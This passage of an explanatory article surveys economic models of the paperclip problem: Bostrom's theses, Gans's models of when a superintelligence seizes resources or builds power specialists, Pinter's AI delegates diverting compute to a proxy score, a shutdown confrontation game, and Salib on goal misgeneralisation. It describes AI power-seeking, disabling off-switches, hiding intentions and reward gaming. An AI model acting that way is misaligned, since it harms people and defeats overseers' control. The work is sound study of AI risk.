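# Economic Models of the Paperclip Problem and of Misaligned Automation

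## The paperclip argument and how economists restate it

The paperclip problem is a thought experiment about a highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It uses up every resource it can reach to do so, including those that people need to stay alive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the thought experiment in 2003, and it has become the standard illustration of a misaligned AI, one whose objective differs from what its makers or users intended. A few economists, along with computer scientists and lawyers using economic tools, have restated the argument in formal models that treat the machine as a producer maximising an objective with limited resources. These models differ in their assumptions about the machine and its resources, and they lead to different outcomes.

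### The thought experiment and its two premises

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) discusses superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom wrote that an artificial mind could have a sole goal as arbitrary as manufacturing paperclips, and would resist "with all its might" any attempt to alter that goal. Later in the paper, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in designing the goal system, and the resulting machine turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom's example is an AI that manages production in a factory and has the final goal of maximising paperclip output.

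*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) sets out the argument's two premises at length. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis therefore requires only that a superb planner might not recognize paperclips as a worthless goal, and it leaves open whether a fully rational being would. Bostrom limits the thesis to which minds are possible, not which ones engineers could easily build, and allows that a very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal.

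According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals would pursue them. These aims include acquiring resources, keeping the final goal unchanged, and staying in operation, since a machine can't make paperclips once it is switched off. Even an agent with a limited goal can keep using resources after reaching it. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recount them, with each check adding slightly less certainty than the last, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it values.

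Both theses have critics. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, questioned them from four directions, including moral realism (if there are objective moral facts, perhaps a sufficiently intelligent mind would be moved by them) and the difficulty of separating human motives into final goals and means. For economists, though, Bostrom's own qualifications matter more. An agent may not find expansion worth the cost if it lacks cheap ways of acquiring resources or competes with others of similar power. Economists study cost and competition, and much of the formal work examines how including them changes the argument.

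### One factory, in an economist's terms

Suppose a town has a hundred identical paperclip factories and three hundred workers. In each factory, the first worker makes 100 boxes a day, the second adds 80, the third 60, the fourth 40, the fifth 20 and the sixth 10. A production function is a formula or schedule, like this one, that gives output for each combination of inputs. An input's marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of that input. Here, the marginal product of labor falls as a factory adds workers, because more people share the same machines.

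Boxes sell for a dollar each and the daily wage is 60 dollars. An owner who wants profit hires three workers, because the third brings in just enough to cover the wage, while a fourth would bring in 40 dollars and cost 60. The town has a hundred of these factories, and with three workers each they employ everyone. No owner gains by hiring or firing, and no worker can find better pay. Economists call this an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their own choice.

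Now one owner, the principal who delegates a task, hands the hiring to a manager, the agent who carries it out. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) likens this old problem of delegation to a standard failure in AI, where designers poorly or incompletely define a system's objective function, the quantity it maximises. The owner wants profit, which was 60 dollars a day, but finds boxes easier to count and tells the manager to maximise those. If the manager must still pay the bills, the factory hires five workers, makes 300 boxes and pays 300 dollars in wages, leaving no profit. Hiring stops at five because the factory could not cover a sixth worker's wages. A manager who could seize workers without paying them would continue until the town ran out, because even a worker who adds only one box a day increases the total.

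The paperclip problem has the same form, with everything useful in place of workers. Let there be R units of land, energy, metal and so on. If the machine uses r of them it makes F(r) paperclips, where F rises with r, and R − r units remain for people. That subtraction is the resource constraint: whatever goes to one purpose is unavailable for others. The machine's problem is to

maximise F(r), subject to 0 ≤ r ≤ R,

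and since every extra unit adds some paperclips, the answer is r = R. People end up with nothing.

Suppose R = 100 and human welfare is W = r^0.1 × (100 − r)^0.9, so that people want some paperclips but mostly want other things. They would choose r = 10 themselves, where W is about 72. If paperclip output is proportional to r, raising r from 99 to 100 increases output by about one per cent but reduces W from about 1.6 to zero. The machine uses that last unit because W is not part of its objective, not out of ill will.

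This toy model reaches its grim answer easily because it leaves out most of what a serious model needs. A serious model has to specify whether the machine maximises paperclips alone or some mixture that includes human welfare or the owner's profit. It also has to specify what limits the machine, which was the wage bill in the town and is only the size of the world in the general version. Finally, it has to explain why people cannot stop the machine. In the town, an owner who found the till empty would dismiss the manager, and the police would come if workers were seized. Nobody could dismiss Bostrom's superintelligence, and it might even persuade the people guarding an isolated computer to let it out. The control problem is the difficulty of ensuring that an agent more powerful than its maker does not act against the maker's interests. The toy model leaves this problem out by assuming that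 r can rise all the way to R.

### AI as an input and AI as an agent

Most of the economics of AI does not address these questions, because the machines in it do not maximise anything. AI is an input in the production function, like steel or electricity, and people decide how much of it to use. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) surveys work of this kind on AI that could change growth as radically as the Industrial Revolution did. The basic set-up is Y = F(K, L), where output Y depends on capital K (machines, buildings, computers) and labour L, and competition between firms makes each input earn its marginal product. AI makes capital more productive, or lets it do jobs that only people could do before. The results concern growth, wages and the labour share (the fraction of output paid to workers). Depending on the assumptions, wages may rise with output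 or fall to almost nothing. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) uses a model of this type in which computers become able to do all economically valuable work, and finds that wages converge to the cost of the computing that would replace the worker.

The town illustrates Restrepo's mechanism. If a robot can do a worker's job for 15 dollars a day, no owner will pay a person more than that. Each factory now uses five workers, human or robot, and makes 300 boxes instead of 240. The owner's daily profit rises from 60 dollars to 225, while three workers lose 45 dollars each. That harm is serious, and in a real town it might be ruinous. But the town as a whole is richer, and the owner's gain of 165 dollars would more than cover the workers' loss of 135, so the remaining conflict is among people over who gets the money.

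If AI is an agent, it has its own objective function, and its owner's wishes count only as far as that function includes them. The newest model of this type is in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* by Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements. Each firm has a fixed amount of computing capacity, which an AI delegate divides between useful work and an unauthorised task. The delegate's objective function includes the firm's profit and a "proxy score", which might reflect passing an evaluation without having solved the problem. The owner would not willingly pay for this score. The delegate diverts capacity to the unauthorised task until the profit lost on one more unit equals the gain in score. The owner knows this but cannot enforce a different use of the capacity.

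Price changes partly limit diversion. Diversion leaves less useful computing for people to work with, so firms want fewer workers, wages fall, and cheaper labour makes the remaining useful computing more profitable. But Pinter also assumes that as total diversion rises, so does the probability of a disaster that destroys part of every firm's output. This risk lowers the return on useful work without affecting the proxy score, so diversion can lead to more diversion, and the economy may have one equilibrium with little diversion and another with a lot. This delegate is far milder than a paperclip AI because its goals also include profit. Still, a firm can lose output because other firms' machines diverted computing, which has no counterpart in the town with robots. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people who had no part in the decision.

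### Have economists neglected the agent?

Joshua Gans (2018), an economist writing for the policy site VoxEU, called the ideas behind losing control of an AI "profoundly economic" and complained that economists had paid them little attention. He partly blamed the standard models, which assume that everyone gains from taking part in a market, whereas a superintelligent machine might take what it wanted. His own model starts from power instead. Naudé (2022) collected similar remarks in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. The Nobel laureate William Nordhaus had found much about robots in modern macroeconomics but "remarkably little writing on Singularity", and Trammell and Korinek had observed that the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe received little direct attention.

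These complaints overlap less than they seem to. Nordhaus's was about runaway growth, which can occur in a model where every machine does what its owner wants. Gans's was about control, which economists have been slower to address. As late as 2025, Hadfield and Koh wrote in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research handbook, that economists had "largely focused on AI as a tool". In the talk *The economics of transformative AI*, an economist divides the subject into growth, labour markets and alignment, and admits to having little to say about alignment.

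Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks economic training itself is partly to blame. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (Byrnes, 2025) starts from two principles with ample historical support. When the population grows, labour keeps its value, because people find new productive things to do. When demand for a manufactured good grows, its price ends up no higher and often lower, because factories expand and methods improve. Both principles apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Byrnes describes as a package of chips, software and robots that can found companies and do research as ambitious adults do. The first implies that AGI should stay expensive, and the second that it should become cheap. Byrnes concludes that demand and supply would keep increasing in response to each other and that the economy would grow by far more than 100 per cent a year, a conclusion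 that economists are trained to find absurd.

In August 2025, Byrnes broadened the criticism, arguing that the words "capital" and "labour" mark a superficial difference, whether something is a human being, and carry many unspoken assumptions. Economists classify AGI as capital, alongside things like injection-moulding machines, whose motives nobody considers. Byrnes also argues that economics courses emphasise the gains from trade, so students may forget that killing people and taking their property is sometimes more profitable. Byrnes further objects to using growth in measured output to gauge how much the world is changing.

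The argument about growth is the weakest part of this. A market can clear every day at that day's price while supply and demand both expand, and the survey by Trammell and Korinek includes models in which growth accelerates without limit, so economists have not simply rejected the idea. The argument about capital is much stronger. A model that treats the machine as capital, K, cannot represent the machine's goals. *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, a 2026 essay, extends this criticism and asks economists to state whether the AIs in their models are agents, whether they own capital, and what system of government keeps property rights secure. One economist who responded to the essay agreed, and said that journal reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups and that small changes to established models are easier to publish.

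Economists can reasonably defend modeling AI as a tool. The choice reflects a forecast of what AI will be like over the period studied, and someone studying wages in 2018 had little reason to give software aims of its own. Naudé, who wants economists to work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects), still regarded such risk from AI as science fiction in 2022 because he saw AI systems of the time as focused agents in very simple situations. That description no longer holds, but he had considered the risk and had a reason for his view. Economics also has concepts that could be used to model AI with its own aims. Principal-agent theory deals with people who pursue their own ends with someone else's resources, and a separate branch of economics studies conflict and theft.

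Economists also neglect the problem less than they did. *What will remain for people to do* describes a growing formal literature on machines that can do all economically useful work, a prospect many economists used to dismiss as fanciful. Pinter cites a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes of AI as self-propagating software under natural selection, and one by Sylvain Chassang on whether alignment with human welfare survives in populations of interacting agents. Some of the newer work only partly answers Gans. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that growth models that weigh the benefits of AI against the chance of extinction, such as Charles Jones's, assume that a misaligned superintelligence would do harm and don't examine its incentives to harm or help people.

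Replacing "manager" with "AI" in an existing model is not enough to fill that gap. Hadfield and Koh resist this relabelling because the evidence that language models have stable preferences is thin and contested, and because developers who train a system to optimise cannot be sure what it ends up optimising. An economist who models the machine as having a known objective, such as making paperclips, assumes that uncertainty away.

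## When a paperclip AI would seize every resource

The simplest version of the paperclip problem assumes that the machine can use all the world's resources but doesn't explain how it gets them. Joshua Gans tried to explain this in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2017 preprint. It became a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in 2018, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2026. Gans first accepts Bostrom's scenario and works out when the AI would take everything. The paper ends with a reassuring argument that a paperclip AI would refuse to build a machine more powerful than itself.

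### The jungle economy

A superintelligent machine could take what it wanted instead of trading for it, so Gans replaced the usual market models with one based on power, from *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007). In that paper, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein rank everyone by strength and let anyone take whatever a weaker person holds. Their examples of nonphysical strength include seniority, which can settle who gets the best spaces in an office car park, and the ability to persuade people to act against their own interests. Gans likewise allows for an AI that gets its way by violence or persuasion.

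The jungle economy is in equilibrium when nobody wants anything that a weaker person holds. This happens if the strongest person chooses first from all the goods, then the second strongest chooses from what remains, and so on. Suppose three people share ten loaves and can eat at most five, four and three. If the bigger eaters are stronger, they get five, four and one. If the ranking is reversed, the person who could eat five gets only three. The final division depends on who is stronger, whereas in a market it depends on who owned what at the start.

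Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the outcome is also efficient in the economic sense that nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. This is a weak standard. A world of nothing but paperclips meets it too, because returning a loaf to a starving person would leave a paperclip AI that holds everything with slightly fewer paperclips. Rubinstein presents the model in public lectures as the opening class at a "University of the Jungle", to draw attention to the implicit message of ordinary economics courses that praise markets for their efficiency.

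These results depend on the limits on appetite. Without them, Piccione and Rubinstein remark, the strongest agent would get all the resources and the equilibrium would be uninteresting. They defend the limits by arguing that people can physically consume only so much. A paperclip AI has no such limit, and Gans starts from this case, which Piccione and Rubinstein set aside.

### Gans's first proposition

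Gans ranks people by strength *s*, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest, and writes f(s) for the resources of a person with strength *s*. These holdings and any unowned resources total X. An AI joins them with no resources of its own. Its payoff, π(x; θ), is the number of paperclips it can make from *x* units of resources with technology θ.

According to Proposition 1, the AI takes everything, and no other equilibrium exists, if two conditions hold:

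- the AI's strength is greater than 1, so that it is stronger than every human;
- ∂π(X; θ)/∂x > 0, meaning that its marginal product is still positive when it already holds all the resources.

Gans leaves out the proof as trivial. If anyone else still held something, the AI could take it and make more paperclips, so the situation would not be an equilibrium. The argument requires that the AI can rob many people at once. Piccione and Rubinstein's definition lets a strong agent take from only one weaker agent at a time, and Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2017), in *Pareto efficiency in the jungle*, showed that this limit can keep the strong agent from getting goods that are useful only in combination. If one weak person holds a left shoe and another holds the right, a strong agent limited to one robbery takes neither, because one shoe is useless alone. Making paperclips requires metal, machinery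 and power together, so Gans uses the version that allows multiple robberies.

The second condition fails for today's paperclip production. Factories make paperclips from certain metals with certain equipment, so a machine that already controlled all of these would gain nothing from a wheat field. Gans concludes that such a machine would leave some resources for people. This conclusion may be too optimistic, because Houba and colleagues also found equilibria in which the strongest agent keeps goods it can't use. It would lose nothing by giving them up, but it would gain nothing either, and weaker agents can't take them back.

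Gans restores the second condition by letting the AI improve its technology. In *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), a Digitopoly blog post announcing the paper, he imagines a technology that makes paperclips "out of pretty much anything". In the formal model, the AI uses θ units of resources for research, which lets it use r(θ) units in total and leaves r(θ) − θ for paperclips. Research has diminishing returns, so the AI keeps investing until one more unit of research would make only one more unit of resources usable, or until it can use everything.

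Suppose X = 100 and r(θ) = 20√θ. Spending 25 units on research makes all 100 usable and leaves 75 for paperclips. If research is half as productive, so that r(θ) = 10√θ, the AI again spends 25 units, but only 50 become usable and 25 are left for paperclips. Further research would use more resources than it made usable, so half the world's resources remain unusable. Even an all-powerful AI with unlimited demand for paperclips therefore takes everything only if research stays productive for long enough. Bostrom's superintelligence would presumably be very good at research, but what research can achieve also depends on physics and chemistry.

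### Paying for power

Proposition 1 assumes an AI that is already stronger than everyone, but Gans points out that a newly activated AI would have a strength of about zero. Its makers would have given it a goal and the capacity to learn, but no special means of taking other people's resources or defending its own. It would have to develop those means, just as it would have to learn to make wire from unusual materials.

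Reaching strength *y* costs c(y) units of resources, and each step up costs at least as much as the one before. In return, the AI can take everything from everyone weaker than *y*. It therefore chooses *y* to

maximise ∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y),

where the integral adds up the holdings of everyone from the weakest person to the person with strength *y*. Going slightly further pays as long as the next person's resources, f(y), exceed the extra cost of overpowering them, c′(y). Power is worth nothing to this AI in itself. It buys power only as a means to more paperclips, as Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts, and only while the price is low enough.

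Proposition 2 gives two conditions, either of which is enough for the AI to choose y = 1 and take everything:

- (i) f′(s) ≤ c″(s) for every *s*, and f(1) > c′(1);
- (ii) f(s) > c′(s) for every *s*.

Under condition (ii), the AI can take more resources from every person than it uses to overpower them. Under condition (i), the net gain from each further step never rises as the AI gets stronger, and it is still positive when the AI reaches the strongest person. The gain must therefore be positive at every earlier step too, so condition (i) is a special case of condition (ii). Condition (i) is useful because it reduces the question to whether the AI gains from robbing the strongest person.

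As a numerical example, suppose the total is 1, everyone holds the same amount, so f(s) = 1, and c(y) = ky², where a higher *k* means that gaining power takes more resources. An AI with strength *y* takes *y* units and keeps y − ky² for paperclips.

If k = 0.25, the marginal cost of power is 0.5y. Even at its highest, that cost is only 0.5, while the strongest person's resources are worth 1, so the AI takes everything. It spends 0.25 on power and has 0.75 left for paperclips. As Gans notes, the AI only has to spend enough to become the most powerful agent for the catastrophe to occur. It doesn't have to turn all resources into paperclips.

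If k = 1, the marginal cost is 2y, which reaches 1 at y = 0.5. The AI stops there, having taken 0.5 of the world's resources, used 0.25 to do so and kept 0.25. Taking everything would use up all the world's resources and leave none for paperclips. The AI takes everything from the weaker half of humanity and nothing from the stronger half, so billions of people could die even without Gans's "paperclip apocalypse".

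With equal holdings, the AI takes everything whenever *k* is 0.5 or less. The result changes if some people hold more than others. The table keeps *k* at 0.75 and varies only who holds the resources.

| Who holds the resources | Strength chosen | Taken by the AI | Spent on power | Left for paperclips | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the weak, f(s) = 2(1 − s) | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
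| Everyone equally, f(s) = 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Mostly the strong, f(s) = 2s | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

When the strong hold most of the resources, the AI reaches the richest targets last, which gives it a reason to seize everything. The real world is probably closer to this case, since states and large companies own a great deal and guard it well. When the weak hold most of the resources, the AI takes more than four-fifths of the total with little effort and leaves the strongest people alone.

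The AI also has to pay its way as it goes. It can't use the strongest person's resources to pay for the power to rob the weakest, so Gans adds the condition

∫₀^y f(s) ds > c(y + dy).

In words, the resources the AI has already taken must cover the cost of reaching the next level of strength. This implies that c(0) = 0, so robbing the first victim requires no resources. If that holds and costs rise smoothly, condition (ii) ensures that the AI has enough resources for every later step.

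A small change to the example can stop the AI at that first step. Let c(y) = 0.01 + 0.25y², so that power has an entry cost of one per cent of all resources. Taking everything would still leave the AI with 0.74 for paperclips, but it starts with nothing and can't pay the entry cost. It stays harmless until someone gives it the money or it earns the money by selling services. Gans observes that philosophers usually answer this difficulty by pointing to an AI's ability to persuade people or trade with them. A commercial AI might need neither, since its owner would give it a budget.

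In economic terms, much of the disagreement about the paperclip argument is over the size of *k*. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence would need few resources to gain power, and under that assumption Gans's model supports his conclusion. The model gives no reason to believe that *k* is low, and nobody has measured it.

### A goal of one million paperclips

Both propositions assume that the AI always has a use for more resources. One precaution is to ask for one million paperclips rather than as many as possible. After the millionth, the marginal product of resources should be zero, so the second condition of Proposition 1 should fail.

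Bostrom replies that a sensible machine "would never assign exactly zero probability" to having failed. The legal scholar John Danaher quotes this reply in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). If the goal is at least a million paperclips, the machine can make spares in case some don't count. If the goal is exactly a million, it can keep checking whether it has succeeded, like Bostrom's machine with its 32 paperclips, and build ever larger computers to do so. Gans adds that the machine might account for the risk that people will use up the paperclips.

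Suppose the AI's payoff is 1 if a million paperclips exist and 0 if they don't. It starts with a one-in-a-million doubt that it has succeeded, and each unit of resources it spends on checking halves that doubt. The first unit raises its chance of success by one in two million, and the hundredth by less than one in 10³⁶. Both gains are tiny but positive, so the condition holds.

A weak motive also does not limit how much power the AI acquires. In Gans's model, gaining power uses up resources and brings in more, and the AI chooses the amount of power that leaves it with the most resources. That amount is the same whether an extra unit of resources is worth a thousand paperclips or a trillionth of a percentage point of certainty. With k = 0.25, the uncertain AI takes everything, as the unlimited maximiser does.

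But that conclusion rests on several assumptions, most importantly Bostrom's own proviso that further checking uses up nothing the AI values. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) connects the general argument to a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, that free information never has negative value for an agent maximising expected utility. The theorem applies only to free information, and even that has zero value when no possible result would change what the agent does next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that having more options can't make an agent worse off if it can still choose the old ones just as easily, but that acquiring resources in practice takes time and may provoke a response.

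Suppose an AI with the goal of making a million paperclips has made them, but sees a one-in-a-million chance that it has fallen short. Seizing the world's computers would nearly eliminate that doubt, but would carry a one-in-a-thousand risk that people fight back and melt the paperclips down. Because the seizure would make failure about a thousand times more likely, the AI should leave the computers alone. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would take the same gamble, because it could gain trillions more. A limited goal therefore makes an AI more cautious in this way only while people can still threaten it.

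The reply also assumes that the AI takes every tiny probability into account. Naudé discusses a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises a fortune later in return for a wallet now, and notes two standard remedies: put an upper bound on utility, or ignore very small probabilities. An upper bound doesn't help here, because the goal of a million paperclips already has one. Ignoring small probabilities does help, because an AI that treated any doubt below one in a million as zero would stop at once.

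Finally, the AI must care about nothing except success. Suppose its designers subtract a billionth of a point from its payoff for each unit of resources it uses. In the checking example, the ninth unit reduces the doubt by about two billionths, which exceeds the penalty, but the tenth would reduce it by slightly less than one billionth, so the AI stops after nine. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, suggests other preferences that would discourage large investments, such as aversion to risk, short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil.

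Bostrom considered one such limit, an AI that is satisfied once it is 95 per cent sure of success, and answered that it might still reach 95 per cent in some way that no human would expect. Danaher was unsure what to make of so many remote possibilities. Bostrom's answer is a weaker claim than the original reply, which was that the machine would have a reason to continue for ever. The harder task for a programmer is to write a limit that covers everything the machine does, including the resources other people or programs use on its behalf.

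### Resistance, destruction and alliances

In Gans's model, becoming strong uses up resources, but exercising that strength does not. Piccione and Rubinstein deliberately made the same simplification, comparing it to the way market models ignore the cost of making deals and enforcing property rights. The reason for it is that a weaker person who is certain to lose gains nothing by fighting, so the goods change hands peacefully.

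That works only if both sides know who is stronger. People would have no past fights with a new kind of machine from which to judge its strength, and Bostrom expects a misaligned AI to hide its intentions until it has a decisive advantage. People who believe they can win will resist, at least at first, and their resistance will cause destruction.

Suppose the struggle in the earlier example destroys a fraction *d* of everything the AI seizes, with equal holdings and k = 0.25. The AI now maximises (1 − d)y − 0.25y², and it still takes everything as long as *d* is no more than one half. At d = 0.5 it ends up with only 0.25 for paperclips instead of 0.75, but seizing any less would leave it with fewer resources still. When 80 per cent is lost, it stops at y = 0.4. Destroying resources as the AI seizes them is therefore a poor defence, because the AI gains whatever survives and would otherwise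 have had none of it.

Damage to the AI itself might deter it better, though the threat can backfire. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which people either trust a machine or try to shut it down first, while the machine either cooperates or fights. Open conflict badly harms both sides. The game can have both a peaceful and a violent equilibrium, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. If the machine expects an attack, its incentive to fight rises, and once that incentive is no longer negative, only the violent equilibrium remains. The jungle economy model leaves out this danger because nobody in it attacks out of fear.

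Gans also assumes that the world has a fixed stock of resources to divide, which doesn't shrink if the AI frightens the people who produce them. In the more recent *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, people can threaten to produce only enough to survive, and even an AI they can't escape takes only part of what they make.

The assumption most favourable to the AI is that people can't join forces. Proposition 1 only requires the AI to be stronger than each person, not everyone combined. Among a hundred people with strengths of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, an AI with a strength of 1.01 takes everything, although the two strongest people together have almost twice its strength. If strengths add up, the hundred people have a combined strength of 50.5. Under the cost formula from the example, with k = 0.25, the AI would need about 640 times all the resources in the world to match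 them.

Alliances have to hold together, however, and *Equilibrium in the Jungle* ends by calling the stability of coalitions a subtle issue. In *Pillage and property* (2006), any coalition can rob a less powerful one with certainty and at no cost, yet a stable balance of power can still emerge. In one version of the model, a coalition's power equals its total wealth. If an AI has half of all wealth and two groups of people have a quarter each, the groups can match the AI together. If the AI robbed one group, it would hold three-quarters and could then rob the other, so each group has a selfish reason to defend the other. This balance is fragile because the AI could overpower both groups if it became only slightly richer.

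An AI too weak to defeat everyone could also recruit one of two human groups by offering it a share of what the AI took from the other. *Coalition formation under power relations* (Piccione and Razin, 2009) models a society in which people's rank depends on the coalitions they form, an idea that could extend to coalitions that include an AI. The group would have to trust the AI to keep its promise after the victory, when it no longer needed an ally.

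## Whether a paperclip AI would refuse to build a more powerful AI

A paperclip AI would also have to trust any powerful machine it built, and the second half of Gans's paper rests on this problem. Gans accepts that the AI would build other machines to do research for it, but argues that it would refuse to build one that could seize resources, because it would have no way to control that machine. This departs from the usual view that a capable AI would improve itself whenever it could, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will", according to *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The idea goes back at least to I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines and so start an "intelligence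 explosion".

### What counts as a control problem

Gans considers an agent with strength *s* who can switch on an AI with strength *s*_A. The agent may be a person or another AI. It faces a control problem if three conditions hold together:

- **Conflict:** π_A(x) ≠ π_s(x), so the agent and the AI have different interests in how the world divides its resources, *x*.
- **Appetite:** argmax π_A(x_A) > ∫₀ˢ f(s) ds, so the AI's ideal quantity of resources exceeds everything that people of strength *s* or less hold.
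- **Strength:** s_A > s, so the AI is the stronger of the two.

An agent who switches on such an AI loses everything to it. The appetite condition matters because an AI that wants little could get it all from weaker people. Suppose that everyone holds the same amount, the total is 1, and the owner has a strength of 0.6. People no stronger than the owner then hold 0.6 between them. An AI that wants 0.3 can take it all from people weaker than the owner, but one that wants 0.8 has to take from the owner too.

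One proposed safeguard is an off-switch. Gans discusses a model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which an AI lets a person keep the switch, because it shares the person's interests and the person may know something it doesn't. He replies that an AI that shares the person's interests poses no control problem. A paperclip AI's goal conflicts with its owner's interests, so it would try to disable the switch.

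Suppose the paperclip AI is deciding whether to switch on another machine. The paperclip AI is new and has a strength of zero, so the integral in the appetite condition is also zero. Any machine that has any appetite for resources therefore satisfies that condition, and any machine with some power satisfies the strength condition. Whether the paperclip AI has a control problem then depends entirely on conflict.

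### Why the specialist stays off

Gans makes two assumptions about what the paperclip AI would have to build:

- **A1:** an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with targeted goals.
- **A2:** gaining power requires capabilities for accumulating power, which under A1 means an AI that specialises in power.

In Gans's first two propositions, the AI can improve on its own. He defends A1 by appealing to the division of labour, which Charles Babbage extended to mental work in 1832. A paperclip AI might build one specialist to turn wood products into usable metal and another to attack buildings and turn them into metal. Gans counts the first as research and the second as accumulating power.

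Proposition 3 states that, under A1 and A2, no AI will switch on a power specialist unless it is one itself. The proof has four steps:

1. The specialist's objective function is the power it accumulates and nothing else.
2. It therefore spends all the resources it gets on more power.
3. The paperclip AI has no power, so the specialist can take everything it owns.
4. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, whereas without the specialist it would make some, so it leaves the specialist off.

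A rule that forced the specialist to hand over any resources it didn't need for power would not help, because the specialist would never have any such resources.

In the earlier example with equal holdings and a cost of 0.25y², an AI that could gain power by itself would have 0.75 left for paperclips. Suppose instead that it must use a specialist and has already earned 0.01 by selling services. The specialist would spend all the world's resources to reach a strength of 2, even though it would have nobody left to rob after reaching 1. The paperclip AI would end up with nothing instead of 0.01.

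The result holds even if acquiring power takes a lot of resources. That may protect the strongest people from the specialist, but it doesn't protect a paperclip AI with no strength. Proposition 3 does require the paperclip AI to foresee these consequences. Gans builds that foresight into his definition of superintelligence, which includes understanding how to self-improve and what would follow. A less perceptive machine might switch the specialist on by mistake, as a human engineer might.

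By contrast, the paperclip AI can safely employ research AIs. They have no power, so it can withhold resources from them. They also won't switch on a power specialist, because it would take their resources too. This part of the argument depends on a sharp line between research and power, which may not exist. For example, a research AI that invented an easy way to dissolve buildings would have given the paperclip AI a weapon.

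Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would remain unable to take resources by force and would get them all through voluntary trade. He infers that its existence could not make people worse off, but this is true only if trading with it is harmless. He also connects the result to proposals to bar AIs from owning property. Nobody had explained how to enforce such rules on a superintelligence. In Gans's model, AIs have their own reason to leave property rights alone, because those rights may protect them better than a dangerous specialist would.

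### A successor that wants more than power

The assumption that the specialist wants only power carries the result. The conflict condition covers any difference in interests, however small, but Proposition 3 assumes that the specialist leaves its maker with nothing. Suppose instead that the specialist takes over the world, keeps a fraction *z* of the remaining 0.75 for itself and gives the rest to the paperclip AI. The paperclip AI gains if

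0.75(1 − z) > 0.01,

which holds for any *z* below about 0.987. It should switch on a specialist that would keep 98 per cent of the proceeds.

Human rulers have often taken a similar risk by raising armies strong enough to overthrow them. They did so in part because generals also wanted pay and honours, and because a ruler could play one general off against another. Gans's assumptions exclude both, since the specialist's only goal is power, and agents in the jungle economy cannot form alliances.

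Gans considers giving the specialist a better goal, such as gathering resources and handing them to the paperclip AI. But he argues that the specialist could never be sure its job was finished. It would not switch itself off if it saw some chance that its maker would need it again, and it would keep accumulating power if it saw some chance of needing more, using resources that could have become paperclips. Bostrom makes a similar argument about a machine that keeps checking whether it has made a million paperclips.

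This reply works against a specialist that aims to be certain of having enough power, but not against one that aims to deliver as many resources as possible. The second kind would count every resource used to gain power as a loss, and would stop seeking power when doing so no longer brought in more resources than it used up. The paperclip AI could also give its successor the same goal it has, to maximise the number of paperclips in the world. The two would then have no conflict, and it would not matter which of them held the resources.

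Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, offers a stronger reply to this copying objection in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He credits Gans with the only earlier formal paper on the question. That paper assumes that an AI could improve only by creating narrower models specialised in power, and that it could not align them. Salib considers both assumptions highly debatable and argues that most AIs would have reason to fear an improved successor even if neither holds.

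An AI that gives its successor a copy of its own objective can create a rival. Suppose the first AI's objective function counts only the paperclips that the AI itself makes. A successor with the same function will count only its own paperclips, so it will have reason to take the first AI's steel. Salib expects goals of this kind to be common, because a training process that rewarded a machine for paperclips made by anyone would teach it very little.

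The larger difficulty is that a trained AI may not have its objective function as its goal. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI was rewarded for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so the AI learned to collect every key. When researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to pursue something that accompanied the reward in training. Salib imagines a paperclip AI that has come to care about bending metal. It trains a successor on the same objective function, and the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to care about casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but the first AI gets less of what it wants. The first AI could easily copy the objective function, but its actual goal is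 spread across billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody yet knows how to read the goal from them.

Salib's reply is convincing for machines produced by training, but it limits Gans's argument. Gans's paperclip AI has a simple, explicit goal that is easy to copy. If training produces an AI whose goals are too complex to copy, that AI is probably not a paperclip maximiser. The claim that an AI would find its successor as hard to control as people find AI is much more plausible for a trained AI with complex goals than for a paperclip maximiser.

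### Improvement without a successor

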